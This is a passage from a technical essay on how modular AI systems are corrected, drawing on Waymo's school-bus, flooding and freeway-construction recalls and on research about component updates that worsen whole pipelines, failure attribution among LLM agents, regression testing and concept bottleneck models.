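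In the notation above, the car requested the value of b from a human assistant, who set it to 0. The corrected condition then lets the car go. This overwrite was practical because the car had already stopped and could wait for an answer, but a cautious default would have been better. The NTSB does not explain why the assistant gave that answer. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

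The Austin district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. That same January, NHTSA opened an investigation separate from the stopped-bus cases, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), after a Waymo hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

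### The regulator's query in November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 cars to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was on every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

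Both statements can be true, and neither shows how well the hotfix worked. The fault was active for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November. If violations then continued until March, the period after the fix lasted 15 to 19 weeks. If there were, for example, 18 incidents in the first period and 22 in the second, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to about 1.3. The number of cars and miles driven also matters, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

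The Austin figures are consistent with a slowdown in incidents. The district had issued 20 citations by 1 December and had documented 23 incidents by 23 January, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. Since NHTSA found that most incidents occurred after the fix, many of the later incidents it counted probably came from other cities or from Waymo's own reports.

Waymo's reply is also weaker than it seems, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and a district that pursues the matter. Months without citations may still include violations, and part of the period fell during the summer holidays. However, the absence of citations after March is some evidence that later changes worked better than the hotfix alone.

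Waymo says that its validation layer checks paths against traffic laws, which include stopping for a school bus, but the layer did not prevent these violations. Perhaps it had no rule for school buses that autumn, or had a rule with an exception for clearing the way. In other cases, the object list may have been wrong about the bus's signals. Waymo has not said which, so it is unclear whether engineers needed to correct a rule or the perception that feeds it.

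### Closing roads to the cars instead of changing the driving

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars that could do the same on higher-speed roads. The fault in this case was in how the car responded to correct information from its perception system.

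The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These measures did not change how the cars drive. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to describe that remedy in an amended report.

This kind of correction leaves the driving system f as it is and restricts the inputs it receives:

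drive with f only if (place, time, weather) is in the permitted set A

Place, time and weather are human-specified even if f is a single network that nobody can interpret. The method therefore works as well for an end-to-end system such as Tesla's as for a modular one, and it only requires knowing roughly where the failures happen.

The restriction also rules out trips that the car would have driven safely. A car that could have handled 999 of 1,000 rainy trips on a road now makes none of them. The restriction doesn't prevent failures outside the predicted conditions, such as when a water main bursts on a dry day. It can also affect driving elsewhere, because trips that avoid the closed roads may put more cars on other streets, where they will meet a different mix of hazards.

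The halt Austin requested during school travel hours would have been a correction of the same type. It would have prevented nearly all the school-bus violations there from the day it took effect, even if their causes were unknown. Waymo judged that the risk did not justify the lost service. It reached the opposite conclusion within hours for flooded roads, where a mistake can leave a car out of control.

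### Freeway construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks on freeways. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and similar events happened five more times on 19 April. The cars had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

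On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered active construction lanes by driving between the cones. Advance knowledge of planned closures evidently did not prevent this. The report gives two causes but does not say which applied to which car. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone. Others may have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. For instance, a car might move into a coned-off lane to keep clear of a lorry. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

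The software remedy, which Waymo began installing on 16 June, addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a safeguard in case the other changes fail, since a car that enters a zone by mistake is less dangerous at 25 mph than at 65. Waymo also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. The company began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and all 3,871 cars had the software by 29 June.

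The failures returned in the autumn, with eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The recall notice for these incidents (26E086), quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes a 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The word "exposure" suggests that the update was meant to route cars away from closures, not necessarily to make them better at recognising cones. If so, the update could have worked as designed and still let cars enter closures that Waymo did not know about.

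A day later, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The department could impose the ban without knowing which component was at fault or having access to the software. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide soon afterwards.

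Waymo filed the recall on 19 November for 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that the company had no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy. It is hard to tell how much the June software had helped, because the later recall covers more cars and adds Waymo's sixth-generation system. Without the number of freeway miles driven, or of construction zones the cars handled correctly, eight incidents in five weeks could be better or worse than the spring's rate.

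The dates in the filings and in the reports on the latest recall allow a comparison of how long each correction took.

| Fault | First event listed | Restriction on where the cars drive | Software or map remedy on all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poles | 21 May 2024 | None reported | After 16 days |
| Gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | None reported | After about 25 months |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None; Waymo refused one in Austin | After 56 days, with later violations |
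| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Within days of the events of 19 April and 18 May | After 79 days, with similar incidents from October |
| Closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 | Still in development in late November 2026 |

Waymo corrected the pole case fastest, and its cause was a score and a map entry. The school bus case was next, and Waymo could describe its cause as one priority overriding another. The slower cases all involved recognising something variable, such as a chain or a line of cones, or deciding how much weight to give it, and no single entry covers every arrangement of cones. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of readable layers from the difficulty of the task, but they are consistent with the idea that a human-specified value speeds up correction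 when the error is in that value, and helps much less when the error is in recognising the scene.

### An officer who disappears from view

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November 2026, also for 4,488 cars, about junctions where a person directs traffic. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November.

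Waymo's car followed the officer's instruction at first, which a planner working only from a list of road users could not have done. Waymo uses its vision-language model to interpret hand signals, and the model passes what Waymo calls "hints" to the faster part of the system. The difficulty seems to have been how the car should act once it could no longer see the officer. Engineers could correct this with an explicit entry that keeps the last instruction in force for a set time, or by training the network on scenes in which a lorry passes in front of an officer. An entry would be easier to inspect, but someone would have to choose how long it lasts. If the time is too short, the instruction will lapse while a long lorry still blocks the car's view. A longer time increases the risk that the car will follow an instruction the officer has since changed.

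## Experiments in which improving one component made the whole system worse

Engineers who correct only one stage of a modular system assume that the other stages will do at least as well with better input. Waymo's school-bus violations, which followed an update to a predictor, suggest that this assumption can fail. It is most likely to fail when engineers have trained one stage on another's output, including its errors.

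### An error that a later stage has learned to cancel

Suppose a car has a learned distance estimator that always reads 2 metres too long. Engineers trained the braking stage on these readings and on recordings of good stops, so it has learned to subtract 2 metres. If d is the true distance to the stop line and B(d) is the right braking for that distance, then

z = d + 2, and g(z) = B(z − 2) = B(d)

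and the car stops at the line. An engineer now notices the long readings in the logs and corrects the estimator, so that z = d. The braking stage still subtracts 2 metres:

g(z) = B(d − 2)

With 20 metres to go, the car brakes as if it had 18 and stops 2 metres short of the line. Removing the estimator's 2-metre error has given the car a 2-metre stopping error, where before it had none. If the estimator had instead underestimated the distance by 2 metres, correcting it would have made the car overshoot the line.

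In the Google paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warn that a model fitted to a badly calibrated input may perform worse when someone corrects the input without telling the team that uses it. They call the general principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model has inputs x₁ to xₙ and the typical values of x₁ change, retraining may change the weight of every other input too. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect.

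Sculley and colleagues also describe teams that train a small model to correct an existing model's output, and later another to correct that one. Eventually an improvement to any single model can harm the whole system, which they call an "improvement deadlock". They argue from experience and report no experiments. Taken literally, the principle is too strong. A new lexicon entry for "Siobhan" does not change how a conventional voice says other words, because no later stage has adapted to an error in the lexicon.

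### People standing in for better components

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues measured such effects in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), using a procedure much like Ng's, in which people correct one component's output by hand. The system they tested captions photographs in three stages. A visual detector lists words for what it finds, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model without access to the photograph turns the list into 500 likely captions. A reranker then chooses the caption that best fits the photograph.

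For 1,000 photographs, paid online workers added or removed objects and activities in the word lists, deleted ungrammatical or nonsensical captions, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten. Workers also judged the final captions before and after each correction. The last column below shows the net reduction in unsatisfactory captions, which measures reach.

| Component that people corrected | Satisfactory captions (%) | Reduction in unsatisfactory captions (%) |
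|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0 | 24 |
| Language model | 59.3 | 4 |
| Reranker | 73.6 | 37 |
| All three | 86.9 | 69 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Some errors could not be corrected at any of the three points. For example, the detector's vocabulary did not include the word "guitar", so no caption could mention one.

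Some corrections made the output worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the word lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1 per cent, but correcting both raised it only to 68.0. Even when given the right verb, the language model often used it in phrases that made no sense, such as "a woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model wrote about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses.

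A fall of 0.7 points is only seven photographs in 1,000 and could be chance. The examples show that correcting a value can make the output worse, but on average correcting the detector helped a great deal. Some corrections also generalized well. Phrases that workers had flagged for these 1,000 photographs removed 16 per cent of the top captions in a set of about 40,000. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850.

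### A better depth model and worse car detection

The workers made each component's output nearly perfect, whereas retraining a component usually makes it only somewhat better. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied such partial improvements in *Fixes That Fail*. They also retrained the later stages after each change, which would have solved the problem in the braking example. They call an update a "self-defeating improvement" if the component scores better on its own test but a later stage gets worse even after being retrained.

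To explain how this can happen, they divide a system's error into parts. Let L(g, h) be the error of a system with early stage h and later stage g, and let L\* be the lowest error that any system could reach. For a given h, let g₁ be the best conceivable later stage and g₂ the best that the chosen type of model can represent. Then

L(g, h) − L\* = [L(g₁, h) − L\*] + [L(g₂, h) − L(g₁, h)] + [L(g, h) − L(g₂, h)]

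The first bracket is the *upstream error*, which comes from information that h fails to pass on. An image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to describe all dogs alike, and a later stage that names breeds will then make more errors. The second bracket is the *approximation error*, which grows if the new output needs a curved boundary between two classes and the later stage can only draw straight ones. The third is the *estimation error*, which grows if the later stage could use the new output but has too few training examples to learn how.

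A system in which two early stages feed a later one can also have a *compatibility error*. If one early stage improves by becoming more like the other, the later stage loses the information that only the old version supplied.

The main experiment used a system that finds cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. A depth model predicts each point's *disparity*, the distance it shifts between the left and right images, and a formula converts this to depth:

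depth = C / disparity

where C depends on the cameras. With C = 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and a point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If the model predicts 1 too little for each, the near point appears 0.26 metres too far away and the distant one 4.4 metres.

Wu and colleagues trained the old depth model to minimise errors in depth, which emphasised distant points. They trained the new one to minimise errors in disparity, which counts those two mistakes equally. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Within 20 metres it fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond 40 metres it rose from 1.12 to 1.20. The next table gives the accuracy of two retrained detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet (higher is better).

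| Test | Old depth model | New depth model | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection got worse because most cars were far away, where the new depth model was less accurate. The drop was only about one point, but it occurred with both detectors. The depth model scored better only on a measure that did not suit the task. A separate test on distant points would have exposed the problem.

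The pedestrian result is more surprising, since the test covered only the range in which the new depth model was more accurate. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were noisier with the new model, and this seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the training data included only nearby pedestrians, both detectors did better with the new model than with the old one. Frustum PointNet reached 46.14, a gain over the original system. Point-RCNN reached 34.20, roughly its score before the two changes.

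In the column for perfect depth, car detection rises from 39.91 to 68.06, so Ng's test would have correctly identified the depth model as the component to fix. Yet an actual reduction in depth error made detection worse, which complicates the idea of reach. In image classifiers trained jointly with their named concepts, even supplying the correct value of a concept sometimes raises the classifier's error.

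Changing one stage can also make results worse when no training is involved. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built pipelines of language-model calls in which each stage normally sees only the previous stage's text. In one pipeline, a stage condensed a maths problem for the next stage. Giving the condensing stage the original problem again made results worse for all seven models on one benchmark, by 0.5 to 7 percentage points, and for three of the seven on another. Giving the original problem to the next stage instead worked much better, raising gemma-3-12B's accuracy on the first benchmark by 23.5 points.

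In a shorter pipeline from the same study, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points because the later stages were not given the problem. Bu and colleagues reduced the loss to 7 points by adding only an instruction that the stage listing the quantities also include "every relationship stated between them". The instruction is a correction point that anyone can read, and it corrected what the stage passed on rather than what it received.

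### Finding the faulty step among several agents

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which component to change, but a team with a failing product first has to find the component at fault. This should be easy in a system of several language-model *agents* (programs that plan, browse the web or write code), because the agents message each other in ordinary language.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such systems. They call a step a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, and they look for the earliest one in each failure. Three experts took about 84 hours to label the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. The researchers then tested language models on the same task. The best method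 for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2 per cent.

Later results are better but still far from reliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, gave a debugging agent the full record of 220 failures, including each agent's input. It named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it named the right step in only 17 per cent, so a log of messages sent is not enough. Letting the debugger rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3 per cent.

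Some much higher scores come from a flaw in the test. The benchmark Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained models on one part of it and got 99.7 to 100 per cent of the steps right. But in those runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after that point, the trained models lost 31 to 99 percentage points. Without such training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56 to 59 per cent of the errors in the original runs, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points when the reasoning was added.

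Part of the difficulty is that a failure may have no single faulty step. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every harmful step in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three agreed on 16.2 per cent, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one expert. The researchers conclude that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. This is partly right, but a developer still has to decide which message or instruction to change.

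The more practical approach is to try the repair. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a language model to identify the step that probably caused a failure and rewrite the plan or instruction there, then reruns the system from that point. It repeats each rerun three times, since one success could be luck. On web-research tasks, 18 to 28 per cent of the reruns succeeded, and on maths problems 49 per cent. Several different edits could each repair the same failure. In the braking example, too, if the estimator's error grew to 3 metres, engineers could bring the car back to the line either by taking 1 metre off the estimator's readings or by having the braking stage subtract 3 metres instead of 2.

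In the harder sets of web tasks, 58 to 67 per cent of the attempts to test a diagnosis were inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the new instruction. One browsing agent had no command for scrolling to the bottom of a page and could not process PDF files. After Ma and colleagues added the command and fixed the PDF handling, the system could solve three of the previously inconclusive tasks. Having separate components made this kind of repair possible, but a person had to work out what was missing.

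Rough diagnosis may be good enough for deciding where to focus effort. In the one hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues examined this way, all their methods and the experts identified the same agent as most often at fault. But a team that wants to correct one behaviour needs an accurate diagnosis of that behaviour.

### What the remedies cost

The direct remedy is to retrain every stage that uses the corrected output. In the braking example, engineers would run the old recordings through the new estimator, retrain the braking stage and test the car's stops. If lane changing and parking also use the distance, the engineers have to do this for all three stages. They also have to know who uses the distance, and Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", such as another team that takes the readings from a log file. Retraining may not be enough, as with the car detectors.

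An easier option is to keep the old signal for the stages that depend on it. An engineer could add 2 metres to the reading sent to the braking stage and give the correct distance to everything else. This takes one line of code and leaves braking unchanged, but someone has to remember the extra 2 metres whenever either stage changes. Frozen copies of signals, which Sculley and colleagues suggest, have the same drawback and also go out of date.

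Whatever else a team does, it needs regression tests on the whole system. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a regression of this kind a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is

NFR = negative flips / cases the old model got right

which is 1 minus locality. Suppose an old system handles 9,000 of 10,000 test cases well and a new one 9,200. The new system may have fixed 500 errors and introduced 300, giving an NFR of 3.3 per cent behind a better average. As the paper's title indicates, no single signal predicts which answers will flip in every setting, so a team can't safely test only the suspicious ones.

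Ruling out rare regressions takes many tests. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. It needs that many whether the change was one line or a new network, unless it can show that the change affects only certain cases.

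Developers can also make compatibility part of training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues, which starts from the problem

minimise L(θ) subject to NFR(θ) ≤ ε

where L(θ) is the new model's ordinary training error and ε is the permitted rate of negative flips, which may be zero. In practice, they add a term that penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs. This can hold back improvement. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) acknowledges that protecting a classifier's old categories can leave it worse at new ones. The developer also has to choose the right output to protect. A penalty on changes to the distance estimator's readings would preserve the 2-metre error, whereas a penalty on changes to the car's stopping position would not.

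A team that buys or downloads a finished component cannot use any of these training methods. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies this situation in question-answering systems, where a team that replaces the search component can only measure which queries get worse.

How much work a modular correction saves depends mainly on the stages that follow the corrected value. The captioning system's reranker was the last stage, so a better choice there couldn't make a later component perform worse. Waymo's exception for active school buses also seems to have acted late. Correcting an early learned stage takes much more work. A team that retrains three later stages and repeats all the tests has done much of the work of retraining an end-to-end system, although its labels are simpler and it can still inspect the values passed between stages when a test fails.

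## Image classifiers and game-playing agents that decide through named concepts

Retraining one stage while leaving the next alone sometimes works very well, as in a system for reading eye scans. Researchers have also built layers of named values into ordinary image classifiers so that a person can overwrite a wrong value. This correction can fail if a value carries information that its name doesn't suggest.

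### A new eye scanner and an unchanged second stage

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built for three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network turns the scan into a tissue map, which assigns each point to one of 15 classes, such as a healthy layer, a sign of disease or a fault in the image. A second network receives only this map and recommends one of four referral decisions, from "urgent" to "observation only".

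The team trained the mapping network on 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues, usually in about three of a scan's 128 slices, and the referral network on 14,884 scans labelled with the right referral decision. On 997 other patients, the system made the wrong decision in 5.5 per cent of cases. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, got 6.7 and 6.8 per cent wrong.

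The system then failed on scans from another manufacturer's machine. The mapping network classified unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina, and 54 of 116 referral decisions (46.6 per cent) were wrong. The team outlined tissues in 527 slices from 152 of the new machine's scans and retrained the mapping network on these and the original 877. It left the referral network unchanged and collected no new referral labels. The error rate fell to 3.4 per cent (4 of 116).

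With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent, so the system may be no better on the new machine than on the old one. But correcting the map clearly removed most of the errors. On 61 scans from a third type of machine, retraining with only six outlined scans cut the error rate from 16.4 to 9.8 per cent.

The correction lasts because it applies to every later scan from the new machine. It also avoided the problem seen in the car-detection experiments, where a new depth model changed the errors that reached the detector. The referral network had learned from automatically produced maps and could have adapted to their errors, but the new maps were evidently similar enough to the old ones for it to keep working.

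De Fauw and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network, which had the same 5.5 per cent error rate on the original machine. Using the tissue map therefore did not reduce accuracy there. They made this comparison only on that machine, so it doesn't show how many new referral labels the end-to-end network would have needed for the other one. It might have needed far fewer than 14,884, because it too could have reused much of what it had learned. The researchers acknowledge that the map gives each point only one label, and that some other diagnoses may depend on information it leaves out.

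### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model uses a short list of named values in place of the eye system's map. To make one, a developer gives one layer of a network one number per concept and trains each number to match people's labels for that concept. As before, h predicts the concepts from the picture x, and g predicts the answer y from the concepts. Let c be the true concepts, L_C the error in the predicted concepts and L_Y the error in the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways of training h and g, each of which minimizes a sum over the training examples.

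| Training | What h minimises | What g minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(h(x), c) | L_Y(g(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(h(x), c) | L_Y(g(h(x)), y), with h already fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(g(h(x)), y) + λ L_C(h(x), c) | The same sum, at the same time |

In joint training, λ sets how much weight is given to predicting the concepts accurately. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training.

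The choice of training method affects what happens when a person overwrites a concept. In independent training, g learns from true values, the same kind the person supplies. The other two methods train g on h's predictions, so it may have adapted to h's errors, as the braking stage did by subtracting 2 metres.

Suppose a model grades arthritis in the knee from 0 to 3 using two concepts, each also rated from 0 to 3:

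grade = 0.6 × narrowing of the joint + 0.4 × bone spurs

For one X-ray, h predicts 1 for narrowing and 2.5 for spurs, so the grade is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6. A doctor sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.6. In a linear layer like this one, the output changes by the concept's weight times the change in its value, here 0.4 × (−2.5) = −1.

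Joint training could produce the same grades with different numbers. Suppose h outputs only half the true value for spurs, and g makes up for it with twice the weight:

grade = 0.6 × narrowing of the joint + 0.8 × bone spurs

For a knee with narrowing of 1 and spurs of 2, h outputs 1 and 1, and the grade is 1.4, the same as the original formula gives for the true values. If a doctor notices the error and corrects the spurs value to 2, the grade rises to 2.2, which is wrong even though both concept values are now right. A large λ discourages this rescaling during training, but a small one has little effect.

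### Correcting knee X-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues tested models on 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had rated ten concepts in the X-rays, including bone spurs and joint narrowing, and had graded the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. The researchers replaced the models' predicted concept values with the radiologists' ratings, starting with the concepts whose replacement had helped most on separate data. Replacing two concepts cut the typical (root-mean-square) error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

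The effect of corrections depended on how the model had been trained. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but better than them when all ten concepts were right. In a jointly trained model with λ = 0.01, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error, because the predicted values no longer matched the concepts closely. The researchers also replaced g, a small three-layer network, with a single linear layer like the one in the example. Corrections then helped less, although the models had been about as accurate before any correction. The researchers could not explain this.

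No doctor took part in these tests. The corrected values came from the data, and most were one radiologist's ratings. In a clinic, a doctor would need time to check each concept and would sometimes get it wrong. Doctors also use these concepts to grade arthritis, so one who had checked all ten could probably give the grade without the model. Overwriting concepts is more useful when they are easier to judge than the answer. For example, many people can see the colour of a bird's wing without knowing the species.

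Koh and colleagues also tested this case, using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Accuracy again improved substantially, but only after several groups of attributes had been corrected. The models got about 3.4 per cent of attributes wrong, so a person would have to find roughly four errors among the 112 attributes of each photograph. The researchers chose the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to identifying the species.

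Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by suggesting which concepts to check. They replace g with a sum of small decision trees that use yes-or-no concepts. For each photograph, the method finds the combinations of up to three concepts whose contributions differ most between the possible species and asks a person to check those first.

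Before any correction, the trees classified 75.9 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 79.8 per cent for the original linear layer. After three combinations, the trees were more accurate. On a version of the test with unfamiliar backgrounds, they needed only one combination to overtake the linear layer, and seven combinations helped them as much as 30 helped the linear layer. The method is therefore worth using only if someone will be available to check and correct it. Even then, some errors may remain. In a related test, some texts were still misclassified after every recommended correction.

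Each of these corrections applies to only one picture. To make them last, a hospital could retrain h on the doctors' saved corrections, but it would then have to test the new model for regressions.

### Information hidden in a concept's value

Most concept bottleneck models pass on a degree of confidence, such as 0.93 for "red wing" (a *soft* value), rather than a yes or no (a *hard* value). A soft value can carry information beyond the concept it represents, which is called *leakage*.

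*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with pictures of handwritten digits. A model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". With equal numbers of odd and even digits, the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

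The concept predictor h was trained before the classifier g, so h received no information about which digits were odd or even. But its confidence that a digit was not a 4 still varied a little from picture to picture, and the variation followed the main differences in shape among the digits. A single number summarising those differences is enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time, and g learned to use the small variations in h's confidence to make that distinction.

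A second experiment used joint training and left out a concept that the task required. Each example depended on three independent numbers, and the model had to decide whether at least two were positive, but it had concepts for only the first two. Mahinpei and colleagues measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, the most that this information allows. The concept model reached 0.999, so its values for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third number.

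This can make a correct overwrite harmful. Suppose, as an invented example, that a value of 0.95 for the first concept means that the first and third numbers are both positive, while 0.75 means that only the first is. A person who sees 0.75 and knows that the first number is positive changes the value to 1. The new value is more accurate about the first number, but it also pushes g's output toward what it would be if the third number were positive. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists leakage and unpredictable interventions among the five main limitations of these models.

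Hard values are the obvious remedy for leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with soft values did well on data whose concepts were designed to be useless for the task, and hard values lowered its accuracy to near 50 per cent, as they should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats separately trained models with hard values as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a good deal of information about the pictures. Twenty such values can distinguish about a million cases, whatever the concepts are called. A person who overwrites a hard value at least knows what information the new value gives g.

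Leakage can also be useful. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* distinguishes extra information about the answer from extra information about other concepts, and suggests that the second kind may help a model correct its errors. If the value for "red wing" also indicates the shape of the beak, g can still recognise the bird when the beak's own value is wrong. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), as its title indicates, also disputes that leakage is simply a fault.

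The evidence mostly suggests, though, that leakage makes corrections less effective. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) added a training penalty for information that the concepts carry about the picture. In a jointly trained bird classifier with soft values, the penalty lowered one leakage score from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent. They then gave the model true values for more and more groups of concepts. Accuracy rose steadily with the penalty but dipped partway through without it, so some correct values made the results worse. Models with hard values eventually became very accurate too, but gained little from the first few corrections.

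### An intervention on 50,000 ImageNet pictures

The largest recent test comes from Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. They started with CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, and added a layer of 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A language model, GPT-3.5, had suggested the concepts for each class. Both the picture and the class name receive a value for every concept. Leaving aside some scaling, the score of a class is

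score = sum of the five largest products Iⱼ × Tⱼ

where Iⱼ is the value of concept j for the picture and Tⱼ is its value for the class. The model chooses the class with the highest score. Changing an I affects one picture, whereas changing a T affects every picture that the model compares with that class.

Shi and colleagues began by increasing the I value of every concept that the labels marked as present in a picture, and then ran the model again. Before this change, the model had classified 81.7 per cent of the 50,000 test pictures correctly.

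| Change to the picture's values | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers made wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small increase for concepts labelled present | 87.1 | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| Increase twice as large | 84.7 | 51.1 | 7.8 |
| Increase four times as large | 77.3 | 52.8 | 17.3 |
| All values replaced with the labels (1 or 0) | 49.4 | 45.7 | 49.8 |

The small increase corrected about 3,750 answers and spoiled about 1,090. Larger increases corrected somewhat more but spoiled many more. Replacing every value with its label, the most literal form of overwriting, spoiled half of the right answers. Shi and colleagues explain that this discards the strength of each value and treats every concept the labels missed as absent.

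The 41 per cent looks less impressive because the intervention used a list of the concepts labelled as present in each test picture, which a user would not normally have. For the training pictures, an object detector produced such lists, but the researchers had it check only for concepts that GPT-3.5 associated with the picture's true class. For a picture of a barber chair, it checked only for things associated with barber chairs. If the test lists were made the same way, they also contained a strong hint about the right answer.

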